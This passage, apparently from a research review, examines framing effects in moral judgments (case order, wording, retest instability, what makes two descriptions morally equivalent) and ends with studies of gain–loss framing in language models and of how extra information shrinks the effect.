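People who had just condemned the push were more likely to give the switch the same rating. When the push came first, 45% rated the two acts equally, compared with 24% when the switch came first. People seem to hold a firm view of the push and adjust their view of the switch to match it, which would explain why the effect is lopsided.

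Demaree-Cotton collected results from several other teams, which follow the same pattern. In the table, the milder case is one like Switch and the harsher case one like Footbridge. *Loop* is a variant in which the side track rejoins the main one, so the trolley stops only because it hits the person there.

| Experiment | Judgment | Milder case first | Harsher case first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanteri and colleagues (2008) | Turning the trolley in Switch is acceptable | 94% | 78% |
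| Lanteri and colleagues (2008) | Pushing the man in Footbridge is acceptable | 46% | 48% |
| Liao and colleagues (2012) | Diverting the trolley in Loop is not permissible | 34% | 56% |
| Wiegmann and colleagues (2012) | The agent should not turn the trolley in Switch | 32% | 68% |
| Wiegmann and colleagues (2012) | The agent should not push the man in Footbridge | 76% | 80% |

The largest shift, 36 points, comes from a study with only 25 people in each order, so its exact size is unreliable. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, found a shift in the same direction among 740 online participants, who judged a set of three trolley cases more leniently when the lever case came first than when it came last. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) calls order effects well established in moral psychology, which seems fair for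 Switch and similar cases but not for dilemmas in general. Judgments of Footbridge hardly change with order, and Petrinovich and O'Neill found that order mattered in a series built from a single kind of dilemma but had no major effect in two other series.

Expertise doesn't protect people from order effects. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found order effects of similar size in philosophers and other academics across three types of case: trolley problems, pairs that contrast harming with failing to help, and pairs in which the same careless act turns out well or badly by luck. In the 2015 study, they tried to eliminate the effect. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider how they would respond to other variants of the scenario or other ways of describing it. They took about twice as long to answer, but the order effect was no smaller. Philosophers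 who specialised in ethics were, if anything, more susceptible than other philosophers, although that difference could be due to chance. Among the specialists, 26% rated the two acts equally when the switch came first, compared with 56% when it came second.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave the same people gain–loss problems modelled on the disease problem. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the first such problem they saw was worded in terms of deaths, and 32% chose it when the wording was in terms of lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. Most of the philosophers said they already knew about framing effects.

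In 2012, the order of the cases affected how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to an end is worse than killing them as a side effect. The gap was 16 points (62% against 46%). This finding did not replicate in 2015, when the gap was 3 points in the opposite direction. Order changes people's verdicts on particular cases more reliably than it changes the general principles they endorse.

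Researchers testing a model can easily remove order effects by starting a new conversation for each dilemma. If they list several dilemmas in one prompt, the order can affect the answers again.

### Who is acting

Some experiments compare a dilemma about "you" with the same dilemma about a stranger. Demaree-Cotton reports that in Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008), 65% of people thought it permissible to turn the trolley when the scenario put them at the switch, and 90% thought so when it put someone called John there.

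Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) used a case in which a traveller can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among non-philosophers, 19% said that "you" would be obliged to shoot and 53% said that "Jim" would be. The pattern reversed among philosophers, with 36% for "you" and 9% for "Jim". In a trolley case from the same research, 89% approved when the agent was "you" and 64% when it was John, the opposite of what Nadelhoffer and Feltz had found.

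Changing the viewpoint produces large shifts, between 25 and 34 points, but nobody could have predicted their direction from the earlier work. Few teams have studied this effect. It is also the least clear case of a framing effect because, as Demaree-Cotton points out, people know things about themselves that they don't know about Jim.

### The evaluative word and the answer format

When researchers ask for moral verdicts, some ask whether an act is wrong and others whether it is inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy, with or without "morally" in front. O'Hara and colleagues assigned each of their 740 participants one of these eight phrasings and had them judge 15 scenarios, ranging from trolley cases to lying, incest and disgusting food, on a scale from 1 (acceptable) to 9 (unacceptable).

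The averages were 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". Adding "morally" made people slightly more lenient, mainly about disgusting acts. The choice of word made no detectable difference to judgments about deceit or about harm and offence. In the other categories it shifted the averages, but not across the midpoint, so acts that people rated as wrong on average were also rated as blameworthy, though less strongly.

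That is reassuring for anyone comparing studies that used different words, but the evidence is limited. *It's not right but it's permitted*, a later study of sacrificial dilemmas with 660 participants, describes previous research on whether these terms are interchangeable as mixed. O'Hara and colleagues also worded every statement as disapproval, so they did not test question polarity. They cite Holleman's (1999) meta-analysis of opinion surveys, which examined a similar effect and found that people are reluctant to say something should be forbidden but quite ready to say it should not be allowed.

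The answer format can affect moral judgments more than the wording does. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies, with 719 participants, that compared directly killing a person to save many others with killing a person indirectly, through some intervening mechanism, to save a few. People thought the direct killing was worse when they rated each act on its own, but better when they saw the two together. The ranking also depended on whether people rated the acts, chose between them, or adjusted one until it matched the other. Researchers testing the effect of wording therefore have to keep the answer format fixed, or they cannot tell whether the wording or the format changed the verdict.

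### Asking the same question again

People also change their verdicts when only the characters' names differ. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, then repeated them about a week later. They changed the names so that people would be less likely to recognise the stories. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it".

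Almost half of the ratings changed (49%), and 14% crossed from one side of the midpoint to the other. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, so they were seldom small. The reversal rate was 8% for a dilemma in which a surgeon could kill a healthy patient to provide organs for five others, and 20% for one in which a bystander could divert poisonous gas from five workers to one. Another 11% or so of ratings moved onto or off the neutral midpoint, so about a quarter of verdicts changed if "neither" counts as one.

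It is reasonable to change a rating for good reasons, but participants who said they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Among the 241 participants who returned for a third round, those who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely to change it again. One would expect people who had thought the matter through and settled on a better answer to keep it.

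More than half of the participants reversed at least one verdict, and most of those reversed only one or two, so the reversals did not come from just a few erratic people. The correlation between the first two rounds was 0.66, the same as in an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues (2017), and questionnaires about moral values are not clearly more stable. Some of this instability may reflect careless answering rather than wavering moral views, but the data are not enough to tell the two apart.

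The 14% is a human counterpart of a model's noise floor, and it affects the two experimental designs differently. In a between-subjects experiment, random reversals happen in both groups and both directions, so they mostly cancel out when the group averages are compared. In a within-subjects experiment, every random reversal adds to the count of people who changed their answer. If 20% of people reversed their verdict between two frames a week apart, and 14% would have done so between two identical texts, the frame would have caused only a small part of the reversals.

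In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. The two ratings differed in 62% of pairs, but the average difference was about one point, and roughly half of ratings change within a week even when the text stays the same. These two percentages are not strictly comparable, because memory probably makes people more consistent within one sitting than across a week, but the right baseline for the 62% is still well above zero.

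Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, used the within-subjects design to study four types of moral framing effect. They argue that comparing separate groups cannot accurately estimate how far framing affects moral judgments, and they conclude that their results strengthen the case that some of those judgments are unreliable. The retest study, published a year later, suggests that any such experiment needs a control group that sees the same frame twice.

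### Does framing make moral judgments unreliable?

Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher who co-wrote much of this research, had already drawn a sceptical conclusion from framing effects in 2008. His target was *moral intuitionism*, the view that some moral judgments are justified without any support from argument. As Demaree-Cotton sets it out, his reasoning has five steps:

1. If our moral intuitions arise in circumstances that make them unreliable, and we ought to know this, then they are not justified unless we can support them by inference from other beliefs.
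2. Where framing affects an intuition, that intuition is unreliable.
3. Framing affects our moral intuitions in a wide range of situations.
4. We ought to know this.
5. So in those situations our moral intuitions need support from other beliefs.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step for the sake of argument but objects to the second. Eyesight makes mistakes too, and we do not conclude that nobody is justified in believing what they see, so the argument depends on how often framing changes the verdict. To estimate this, she took the percentage-point gap between frames in each experiment she could find. Among the significant effects, the gap averaged about 20 points, so she inferred that about 80% of judgments would have been the same in the other frame. By comparison, Sinnott-Armstrong's example of a clearly unacceptable chance of error was 45%.

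Her figures may even overstate how unreliable intuition is, because someone whose verdict changes with the frame may still be right in one of the two frames. If 20% of judgments depend on the frame, framing guarantees an average error rate of only 10% across the two frames, though people may also be wrong for other reasons.

McDonald and colleagues object that a gap between two groups is not the chance that a randomly chosen person's judgment depends on the frame. They are right, because the gap gives only the minimum share of people who would change their answer. The true share can exceed that minimum by more when answers are more evenly split. In the Switch experiment by Lanteri and colleagues, 6% found turning the trolley unacceptable in one order and 22% in the other. If the 6% are all among the 22%, 16% of people would change their answer, and if the two groups don't overlap, 28% would.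 Demaree-Cotton's method gives 16%, which is at most 12 percentage points too low. In the Loop experiment, where the figures were 34% and 56%, the share could be anywhere from 22% to 90%.

The viewpoint experiments show that framing can shift people's verdicts in opposite directions. If Tobia and colleagues had pooled equal numbers of philosophers and non-philosophers, about 28% would have said that "you" must shoot the captive and 31% that "Jim" must. A reader would have seen a gap of 3 or 4 points and concluded that the frame hardly mattered, even though at least 30% of the verdicts depended on it. So Demaree-Cotton's 80% is best read as an upper limit on the share of judgments that framing does not change.

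The objection doesn't establish the opposite conclusion, though. McDonald and colleagues say their analysis shows that moral intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests. They describe her review as mainly about gain–loss framing, but every effect in her table concerns either the order of cases or whether the agent is "you" or a stranger. Their d of 0.50 comes mostly from the disease problem, which she deliberately left out. Neither figure refutes the other, because the two reviews summarise almost entirely different experiments.

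They also disagree about how much reliability is enough, which no experiment can settle. Demaree-Cotton is inclined to think that 80% reliability is enough for a judgment we hold provisionally. She adds that dilemmas are a hard test because they are unusual and people have weak opinions about them, and she expects framing to matter less for everyday moral questions. McDonald and colleagues reply that moral mistakes can break up friendships and divide societies, so the standard should rise with the stakes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make the same point about retesting. They argue that an aeroplane has to be more reliable than a skateboard, and these dilemmas are about who lives. If people reverse one verdict in seven when the wording stays the same, intuitionists have a problem even without framing effects.

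Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, takes a position between the two. Even if framing seldom changes which side people take, it can change how strongly they take it, and Andow argues that this alone is a problem for moral philosophy. In the trolley cases from O'Hara and colleagues' experiment, for example, the average rating was 3.7 in one order and 4.9 in the other, both on the acceptable side of the midpoint. Counting verdicts based on those averages would show no change, but a philosopher who gives firm intuitions more weight than faint ones would reach different conclusions from the two orders. This is also a reason to record a model's stance as well as its verdict.

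*Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?* (Andow, 2018) tested whether people's views about which features of a case matter morally are less affected by framing than their verdicts on the case. The results were not strong enough to vindicate intuitionism, but Andow thinks they shift the burden of proof onto those who say that framing distorts these views too.

A different defence of moral judgment is that people can correct their inconsistencies. In *Fallible but improvable*, participants judged all the pairs a second time. Inconsistency fell by 23% on average among those who saw the cases separately again and by 38% among those who saw each pair side by side. A third group also saw their earlier answers and had to say whether those answers were consistent. Their inconsistency fell by 48%, but the difference from the side-by-side group could be due to chance.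 Schwitzgebel and Cushman had told philosophers to imagine other ways of describing each case, which did not help, so showing people the matching case apparently does more than asking them to think of it. Having someone else point out the problem may also help, since *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others’ moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) found that people spot inconsistency more readily in other people's judgments than in their own. But more than half of the original inconsistencies in *Fallible but improvable* remained at least in part after the second round, including many that participants had acknowledged.

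## When two descriptions state the same moral facts

Showing people two cases exposes an inconsistency in their judgments only if the cases match. Many psychologists have assumed that two frames are equivalent if their numbers are arithmetically consistent. Mandel (2022) warns in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference* that where this assumption is false, an experiment supports no valid conclusion about framing effects, or therefore about human rationality.

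Two descriptions can be equivalent by a loose standard and fail a stricter one. Three standards matter here, and each adds a demand to the one before it:

- *Outcome equivalence*: both descriptions give every option the same possible outcomes with the same probabilities.
- *Information equivalence*: a reasonable listener also learns the same things from both descriptions about what will happen and how good or bad it is, including anything the wording only implies.
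- *Moral equivalence*: the descriptions also match in every feature that any moral theory in contention treats as relevant, such as who brings an outcome about, what they intend, and whether they cause it or merely let it happen.

The term "information equivalence" comes from Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*. Frames are information equivalent if they convey the same information relevant to the choice. What counts as relevant depends on the chooser's values. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their outcomes, treats fewer facts as relevant than someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die. A morally equivalent reframing must preserve every fact that any moral theory in contention treats as relevant. The phrase "in contention" is needed because anyone can invent a theory on which the narrator's accent matters. Deciding which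 theories to take seriously is a moral judgment, so researchers should state which ones they considered.

Requiring the two descriptions in a fair test to be synonyms would be too strict, because hardly any reframing would qualify. The linguist Bart Geurts pointed out that welcoming the rescue of 200 people is not the same as welcoming the deaths of 400, so the two descriptions of the sure programme are not synonyms. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) doubt that this matters unless the difference in meaning also conveys different information.

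### Whether "200" means "at least 200"

In the disease problem, the two sure programmes meet the standard of outcome equivalence only if "200 people will be saved" means that exactly 200 of the 600 will be, leaving 400 to die. David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, argued in 2014 that many people read the phrase as "at least 200", and read "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On those readings the programmes differ, because programme A might save more than 200 people and programme C cannot.

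The difference could be large. Yeo's *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*, a paper about how doctors describe treatments, considers a reader who thinks every number compatible with "at least" is equally likely. For that reader, programme A saves between 200 and 600 people, or 400 on average, which is twice the gamble's average. Programme C lets between 400 and 600 die, so it saves 100 on average, half the gamble's average. Someone who only wanted to save as many people as possible would then choose A in one frame and D in the other, the pattern that Tversky and Kahneman took as a violation of invariance. Few readers can have treated every number as equally likely, but a weaker version of the same reading would push choices in the same direction.

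*Rationalising Framing Effects* (Fisher, 2020) describes three experiments in which Mandel tested the idea. In the second, separate groups chose between a sure plan and a gamble in a scenario where 600 people were stranded in a war-torn region. With the usual wording, 58% chose the sure plan in the gain frame and 26% in the loss frame. With "exactly" in front of the number, the figures were 59% and 43%, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

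The 16-point gap was not significant, but this is weak evidence that the effect had disappeared. With about 38 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 22 points either way, so the true gap could have been zero or as large as the 32 points Mandel found with the usual wording. The drop from 32 points to 16 was not significant either (p = .293).

In the third experiment, Mandel asked people how they had understood the number. When the sure plan mentioned only the people saved or only the people who would die, 64% said they had read it as "at least" and 30% as "exactly", according to Yeo. The framing effect appeared only among those who reported the "at least" reading. However, people answered after choosing a plan, and critics suggested that they may have picked whichever reading made their choice look sensible.

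Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the second experiment with about 98 people in each group and reported the results in *Exactly* (Joe and Leif, 2013), a post on the research blog Data Colada. The framing effect was strong even with "exactly" in the text (p < .001). Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used the word in a classroom version for years and found the effect every time.

Mandel replied that the two sets of results do not differ significantly, which is true, but largely because the original groups were so small. He also noticed that participants in the replication hardly distinguished "exactly" from "at least", which is odd if they were reading closely. But Fisher cites Chick, Reyna and Corbin, who used Mandel's "exactly" wording, added instructions meant to ensure the exact reading, and still found an effect.

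Another way to remove the ambiguity is to state both how many people live and how many die. Several earlier experiments, most with fewer than 100 people in the relevant comparison, had found that this eliminated the framing effect. DeKay (2026) tested it in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* with 1,697 American adults, who each made four choices about a disease, a drought, an investment or a wildfire. The effect shrank by more than half but did not disappear.

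| Experiment | Description of the sure option | Chose it in gain frame | Chose it in loss frame | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel (2014) | Usual wording | 58% | 26% | 32 |
| Mandel (2014) | With "exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 |
| Simonsohn's classes, 250 students | With "exactly" | 63% | 25% | 38 |
| DeKay | Usual wording | 76% | 52% | 24 |
| DeKay | Both halves stated | 75% | 65% | 10 |

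DeKay explains the last row by proposing that "400 people will not be saved" sounds milder than "no people will be saved", even in a complete description. DeKay's model based on this idea scores "no people will be saved" at −1 and, in its best-fitting version, the milder phrase at −0.23. A complete description of the sure option gets the average of its good and bad halves. In the gain frame, that is the average of +1 and −0.23, or about 0.39, and in the loss frame it is about −0.39. The usual incomplete descriptions score +1 and −1, so the model predicts that complete ones will produce about 0.39 of the standard effect, which is close to the observed result.

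So "at least" readings may account for part of the framing effect, but probably not all of it. Fisher adds that even where they do, they may not excuse it, because people could be wrong to read the numbers that way. Against the "at least" reading, readers of the 1981 problem are told to treat the figures as exact scientific estimates, and a speaker who expected more than 200 survivors would normally have said so. In favor of it, the figures are still only estimates, and the sure option leaves the fate of 400 people unstated while the gamble accounts for everyone. Fisher thinks settling the matter requires a theory of what number words mean in context. Anyone writing a new test can avoid the question by following Yeo's advice to doctors to write "exactly" or to state both how many people survive and how many die.

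### What a choice of words gives away

Suppose a doctor tells you that 85% of patients survive a new treatment, when they could have said that 15% die. People tend to mention survival when the rate is better than usual, so you might reasonably guess that the older treatment was worse. Sher and McKenzie call it *information leakage* when a listener can infer something from the speaker's choice between two logically equivalent wordings. The wordings are then not information equivalent, and a sensible listener may respond to them differently.

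In one of their experiments, each participant sat in front of two clear cups, one full of water and one empty. The researchers asked them to pour half the water into the empty cup, and then to put either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" at the edge of the table. Both descriptions now fit both cups, but people who heard "half-empty" were more likely to choose the cup that had started full. They evidently took the phrase to describe a cup that had lost water.

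The cups show that people draw such inferences, but not that the inferences cause framing effects. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Leong and others that comes closer to showing that they do. One group read that a basketball player "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots", and rated the player as more valuable when the description said "made". A second group read the same descriptions and estimated how often a typical player scores. Members of a third group saw both shots made and shots missed, alongside an estimate from someone in the second group. They rated the player more highly if the estimate came from someone who had read "made", so the inference alone was enough to reproduce the effect. People who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to guess what was typical, showed a much smaller framing effect.

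Evidence on whether people discount uninformative wording is more mixed. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,211 people. The framing effect consistently shrank when the speaker and listener were competitors, as it should if listeners treat wording as advice. It shrank only occasionally when the speaker had little freedom to choose the words. This is some evidence against the leakage account, because wording reveals little about a speaker who had little choice over it.

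Leakage can also explain a framing effect without justifying it. According to McKenzie and colleagues, a listener's response is justified only if the circumstances that lead a speaker to choose a frame are also a good reason for that response. They do not think anyone has shown this for the disease problem. Each version describes both programmes in the same kind of wording, so it is hard to see how a speaker's preference for "saved" could be a reason to choose the sure programme over the gamble.

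Moral dilemmas raise the same difficulty. Someone who asks whether you should "pull the lever and kill the one" probably disapproves of pulling it. Levy (2022) argues in *Framing provides reasons* that if framing is a form of implicit testimony, rational people will change their preferences in response to it. This is persuasive when the speaker knows more than the listener, as a doctor does. In the lever case, though, the text already states who lives and who dies, and the speaker's disapproval adds no facts about the trolley. You might still give weight to the moral opinion of someone you trust, but in an experiment the wording is chosen at random and expresses nobody's opinion. If a researcher said so in the prompt and the verdict still changed, leakage would do little to justify the change.

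Once the two frames of the disease problem are logically equivalent, little more is needed to make them morally equivalent. In both, the same officials adopt the same programmes, and the disease causes the deaths. When each option states both how many people will live and how many will die, the problem is about as close to an equivalent reframing as researchers are likely to get, although this fairer version also produces a smaller framing effect in people.

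### When neither option is better

McKenzie and colleagues also argue that people can choose differently in two equivalent frames without making a mistake. Description invariance assumes that a rational person has a complete ranking of the options, and they see no good reason why anyone must have one.

Suppose you think it would be wrong to kill one person to save two and right to kill one to save twenty, but you have no exact threshold. At five, your values don't settle whether to kill the one, and they still don't at six. This differs from indifference, because if you were exactly indifferent at five, saving one more life would make you favor killing the one. Since you don't rank the two options, you could pull the lever in one frame and leave it alone in the other without either choice going against your values.

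This defence works better for choices than for verdicts. "I would pull the lever" picks one of two options, and people sometimes have to pick arbitrarily, but "Pulling the lever is wrong" is a claim about the act. Someone with no settled view who asserts that claim in one frame and denies it in the other has overstated their view at least once. Forced-choice tests encourage this by leaving out the accurate answer, so adding an "unsettled" option would be fairer.

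Kahneman and Tversky's practical test of invariance relies on respondents to recognise that the two versions are equivalent. They believed that people who saw their own conflicting answers wished they had been consistent, but McKenzie and colleagues found only anecdotes to support this. In a 1993 study by Frisch, among people who had shown the framing effect in the disease problem, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said the two versions should be treated the same.

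McKenzie and colleagues asked the same question on a scale from −3 (unreasonable to answer differently) to 3 (reasonable). People who had changed their choice averaged 1.3, and those who had not averaged 0.1. Arguments for and against invariance hardly changed either group's ratings. People who have just changed their answer have an obvious motive to call that reasonable, and the analysis excluded almost half of the participants for failing a comprehension question. Still, even the consistent respondents did not, on average, rate answering differently as unreasonable, so researchers cannot rely on general agreement to establish that two frames are equivalent.

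### "Should" and "should not"

A researcher who reverses a question has to know which pairs of answers conflict. Logicians would call "you should pull the lever" and "you should not pull the lever" *contraries*, because they cannot both be true but can both be false. "Permissible" and "not permissible" are *contradictories*, so exactly one of them must be true.

The difference matters for anyone who thinks pulling the lever is optional.

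| View of pulling the lever | "You should" | "You should not" | "It is permissible" | "It is not permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | Agree | Reject | Agree | Reject |
| Optional | Reject | Reject | Agree | Reject |
| Forbidden | Reject | Agree | Reject | Agree |

Someone who rejects both "should" statements is therefore consistent, and a test that counts this as a contradiction penalises them for an ordinary moral view. Agreeing with both is a contradiction, unless the respondent believes, as some philosophers do, that someone in a real dilemma can have conflicting obligations. If the statements use "permissible" and "not permissible" instead, a respondent who agrees with both or rejects both has made a mistake.

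Everyday English blurs the distinction. "I don't think you should pull the lever" literally allows that pulling is optional, but most people would take it as advice against pulling. Yes-or-no answers add another ambiguity. If the question is "Should you not pull the lever?", "no" could mean either that you should pull it or that you shouldn't. Having the respondent choose between complete statements is safer.

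Some changes to a question make it a different question. In a 2018 experiment by Andow, only 72% of people agreed that the death of an innocent bystander "counts against" pushing the bystander in front of a trolley. Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that many had read this as asking whether pushing was wrong overall. When he blocked that reading, agreement rose to about 90%. A fact can count against an act that is still permissible, so a respondent who says that the death counts against pushing but that pushing is not wrong has not changed their mind.

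### Changing what happens if nobody acts

A default switch reverses the usual lever case, so that the trolley is already heading for the one worker and pulling the lever would send it towards the five. The two possible outcomes are still one death or five.

A consequentialist can call these versions equivalent. One death is better than five, so you should pull the lever in the usual version and leave it alone in the switched one. But many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and for them the switch changes a morally relevant feature. To prevent five deaths, they would have to kill one person in the usual version but do nothing in the switched one. They may refuse to pull the lever in either version, so that five people die in the usual version and one dies in the switched one.

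When a reframing switches the default outcome, whether the verdict counts as changed depends on whether the researcher records the action or the preferred outcome. A consequentialist's action changes but their preferred outcome doesn't, while the reverse is true of someone who never pulls the lever. Both are consistent, so a flip rate for default switches means little until the researcher decides which moral theory to assume.

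The test can still catch some errors. A respondent who pulls the lever in both versions kills one to save five and then kills five to save one, which no familiar moral theory recommends. That looks like a bias towards action. Refusing both times is harder to interpret, since it could reflect a principle about doing harm or just a habit of choosing inaction.

Defaults can also leak information. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a default someone has chosen may suggest a recommendation. Nobody chose the trolley's track, but in a dilemma about a hospital's standard protocol, a reader could reasonably assume that the hospital had reasons for adopting it.

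### One dilemma, eight changes

In a plain version of the lever case, a trolley will kill five workers unless you pull a lever, which will divert it and kill one other worker instead. Nobody else is in danger. The question is whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, and the possible answers are "permissible" and "not permissible". An equivalent reframing must preserve everything in the three middle columns.

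| Change | What the new version does | Outcomes | Information | Other moral features | Is a changed verdict a fault? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain–loss wording | Replaces "exactly five of the six will live" with "exactly one of the six will die", and rewords inaction to match | Same | Same, apart from possible leakage | Same | Yes |
| Option order | Lists "not permissible" first | Same | Same | Same | Yes |
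| Question polarity | Asks whether pulling the lever is impermissible | Same | Same, apart from a possible hint of disapproval | Same | Yes, if the answers contradict each other |
| Paraphrase | Describes a tram with failed brakes rolling towards five track workers | Same, with care | Same, with care | Same, with care | Yes, after a check of the text |
| Narrator's viewpoint | Lets the lone worker tell the story | Same | Different | Disputed | Not necessarily |
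| Default switch | Sends the trolley towards the one unless you act | Same | Same about outcomes | Different | Not by itself |
| Added justification | Adds "because five lives outweigh one" | Same | Different | Same, if the reason adds no facts | Not necessarily |
| Picture in place of text | Shows the tracks, the workers and the lever | Often unclear | Usually different | May differ | Only if the respondent recovered the same facts |

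The gain–loss version in the table is stricter than the "save" and "kill" wordings that Petrinovich and O'Neill used, because it only states one number in two ways. "Save the five" and "kill the one" mention different people, and "kill" also emphasises who caused the death. Both phrases are still true of the same act, so a reader who knows the whole story should not change their verdict.

Changing a single word can stop a paraphrase from being equivalent. If "will kill" becomes "could kill", the deaths are no longer certain, and if "workers" becomes "trespassers", some readers will think that the people on the track are partly to blame. Asking someone who does not know the test's purpose to list the facts in each version can help catch such changes.

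Changing the narrator changes the source of the information, and readers can sensibly be wary of the lone worker's account because the worker has an obvious interest in the outcome. This reason for judging the case differently mostly disappears if the researcher stipulates that every statement is true. Replacing "you" with a named stranger is a separate change, and moral theories disagree about whether it matters. Dabbagh reports that in Andow's experiments it made little or no difference to what people thought counted for or against an act, which suggests that any effect on verdicts comes from how people weigh those considerations.

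Adding a justification to a dilemma tests whether an argument can persuade the respondent. The justification "because five lives outweigh one" contains no new facts about the trolley, and an ideal reasoner would already have considered it. An ordinary reasoner might have missed it, and changing an answer after hearing a good argument is not a fault. A change would be more worrying if the justification were irrelevant, or if the respondent simply adopted whichever side came with a reason.

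Explanations can also change the facts that readers infer. In Jou, Shanteau and Harris's version of the disease problem, there was only enough of a rare cure for 200 people, and the framing effect disappeared. According to Fisher, Mandel found that this background led people to read "200 will be saved" as "at most 200".

Equivalence is hardest to achieve when one of the descriptions is a picture. A drawing can show five people on one track and one on another, but it cannot easily show that death is certain, or what will happen if nobody touches the lever. It also has to show details that the text left out, such as the workers' age, build and clothing. If the lone worker looks like a teenager, the drawing has added a feature that many people consider morally relevant. A photograph or screenshot of the written dilemma avoids most of these problems if the respondent can read it. With a drawn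 scene, the researcher first needs to ask what the respondent sees, and then present that same description as text to find out whether the verdict depends on the picture itself or on the facts it conveyed.

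## Language models given the gain–loss problem

In 2023 Binz and Schulz reported that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, showed a framing effect on classic psychology vignettes. Newer models also show this effect. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025. The models made 11,519 choices between a safe option and a gamble, without working through the problem before answering.

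The four scenarios were an outbreak affecting 600 people, a threat to a $600,000 reserve fund, a storm endangering 600 units of municipal equipment and a wildfire near 600 hectares of forest. In each, the safe option saved a third for certain, and the gamble saved either everything or nothing. The gamble's chance of success was 1 in 3 in the outbreak and the storm, and between 10% and 50% in the other two.

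The original outbreak and fund scenarios described gains, while the storm and wildfire scenarios described losses. Comparing only those could not have separated the effect of wording from the effect of topic, so Chandramouli and Gernand also wrote a version of each scenario in the opposite wording. They added two paraphrases of each original and ran every version 30 times per condition, each time in a new conversation with the options in random order.

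The table covers the original and mirrored scenarios. The gap is how much more often a model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording, in percentage points. The last three columns show the gap when models could first open two, three or four information cards.

| Model | Safe choices, gain wording, no cards | Safe choices, loss wording, no cards | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
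|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, the gaps ran from 27 to 79 points, and most were larger than the 20 to 30 points typical of human replications. The comparison is rough, though, because each gap comes from one model's repeated answers to a handful of prompts. The no-card gap also varied across the original wording and its two paraphrases, by 7 points in the most consistent model and by 50 in the least consistent.

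### Reading more before choosing

Each scenario came with seven cards, covering cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who is affected. A model saw the cards' names, picked as many as its limit allowed, read them and then chose an option. With two cards, the gap shrank in every model. But Chandramouli and Gernand could conclude that the gap was negligible (under 10 points) in only 2 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit.

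The cards mostly favour the safe programme, which makes the shrinkage hard to interpret. In the outbreak, the safe programme takes effect immediately and has mild side effects, while the gamble takes two weeks to work and has unknown side effects. Only the benefits card gives the gamble an advantage. A model that leans towards the gamble under loss wording is therefore given mostly reasons to avoid it. These can move its answers towards the safe option and narrow the gap, even if the wording affects it as much as before.

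The cards also restate the outcomes, some as things saved and others as things lost. Describing the safe option both ways shrinks the framing effect in people, and it might do the same here. It cannot explain most of the change in GPT-4.1, though, because with two cards that model opened the benefits card, the only one to describe outcomes as saved or kept, in just 12% of runs. Its safe choices under loss wording still rose from 38% to 89%. Some of the rise may come from the format, because the models answered in one step without cards and in two steps with them.

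Between two and four cards, the format stayed the same, and the gap shrank further in four models but grew in Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini opened the benefits card in 41% of runs at two cards and 86% at four, which may have led it back to choosing the gamble. But GPT-4.1 also opened that card far more often at four cards, and its gap kept shrinking.

Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios to 198 students. When students opened at most one card, they took the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. When they opened more, there was no clear difference. This is weak evidence about framing, because the gain scenarios always came first and covered different topics from the loss scenarios. The students also chose how many cards to open, and they opened fewer in the later scenarios, perhaps because they were tired. The comparison therefore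 cannot show that information protects people from framing, or that the models are more susceptible than students.

### When a model knows the experiment

Most of the gap that remained in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o with cards came from one scenario, the outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". GPT-4.1 took the safe option in 73% of those runs and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96% in every other scenario. Excluding the outbreak, their gaps were at most 3 points.

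That scenario is also the closest to Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, which was probably in both models' training data. If a model recognises the problem, the test could overstate or understate how much framing affects it. Accounts of the experiment report that most people switch from the sure programme to the gamble, so a model could reproduce the human pattern from memory. They also explain that the two versions are equivalent, so a model could choose the same option in both and appear immune to framing.

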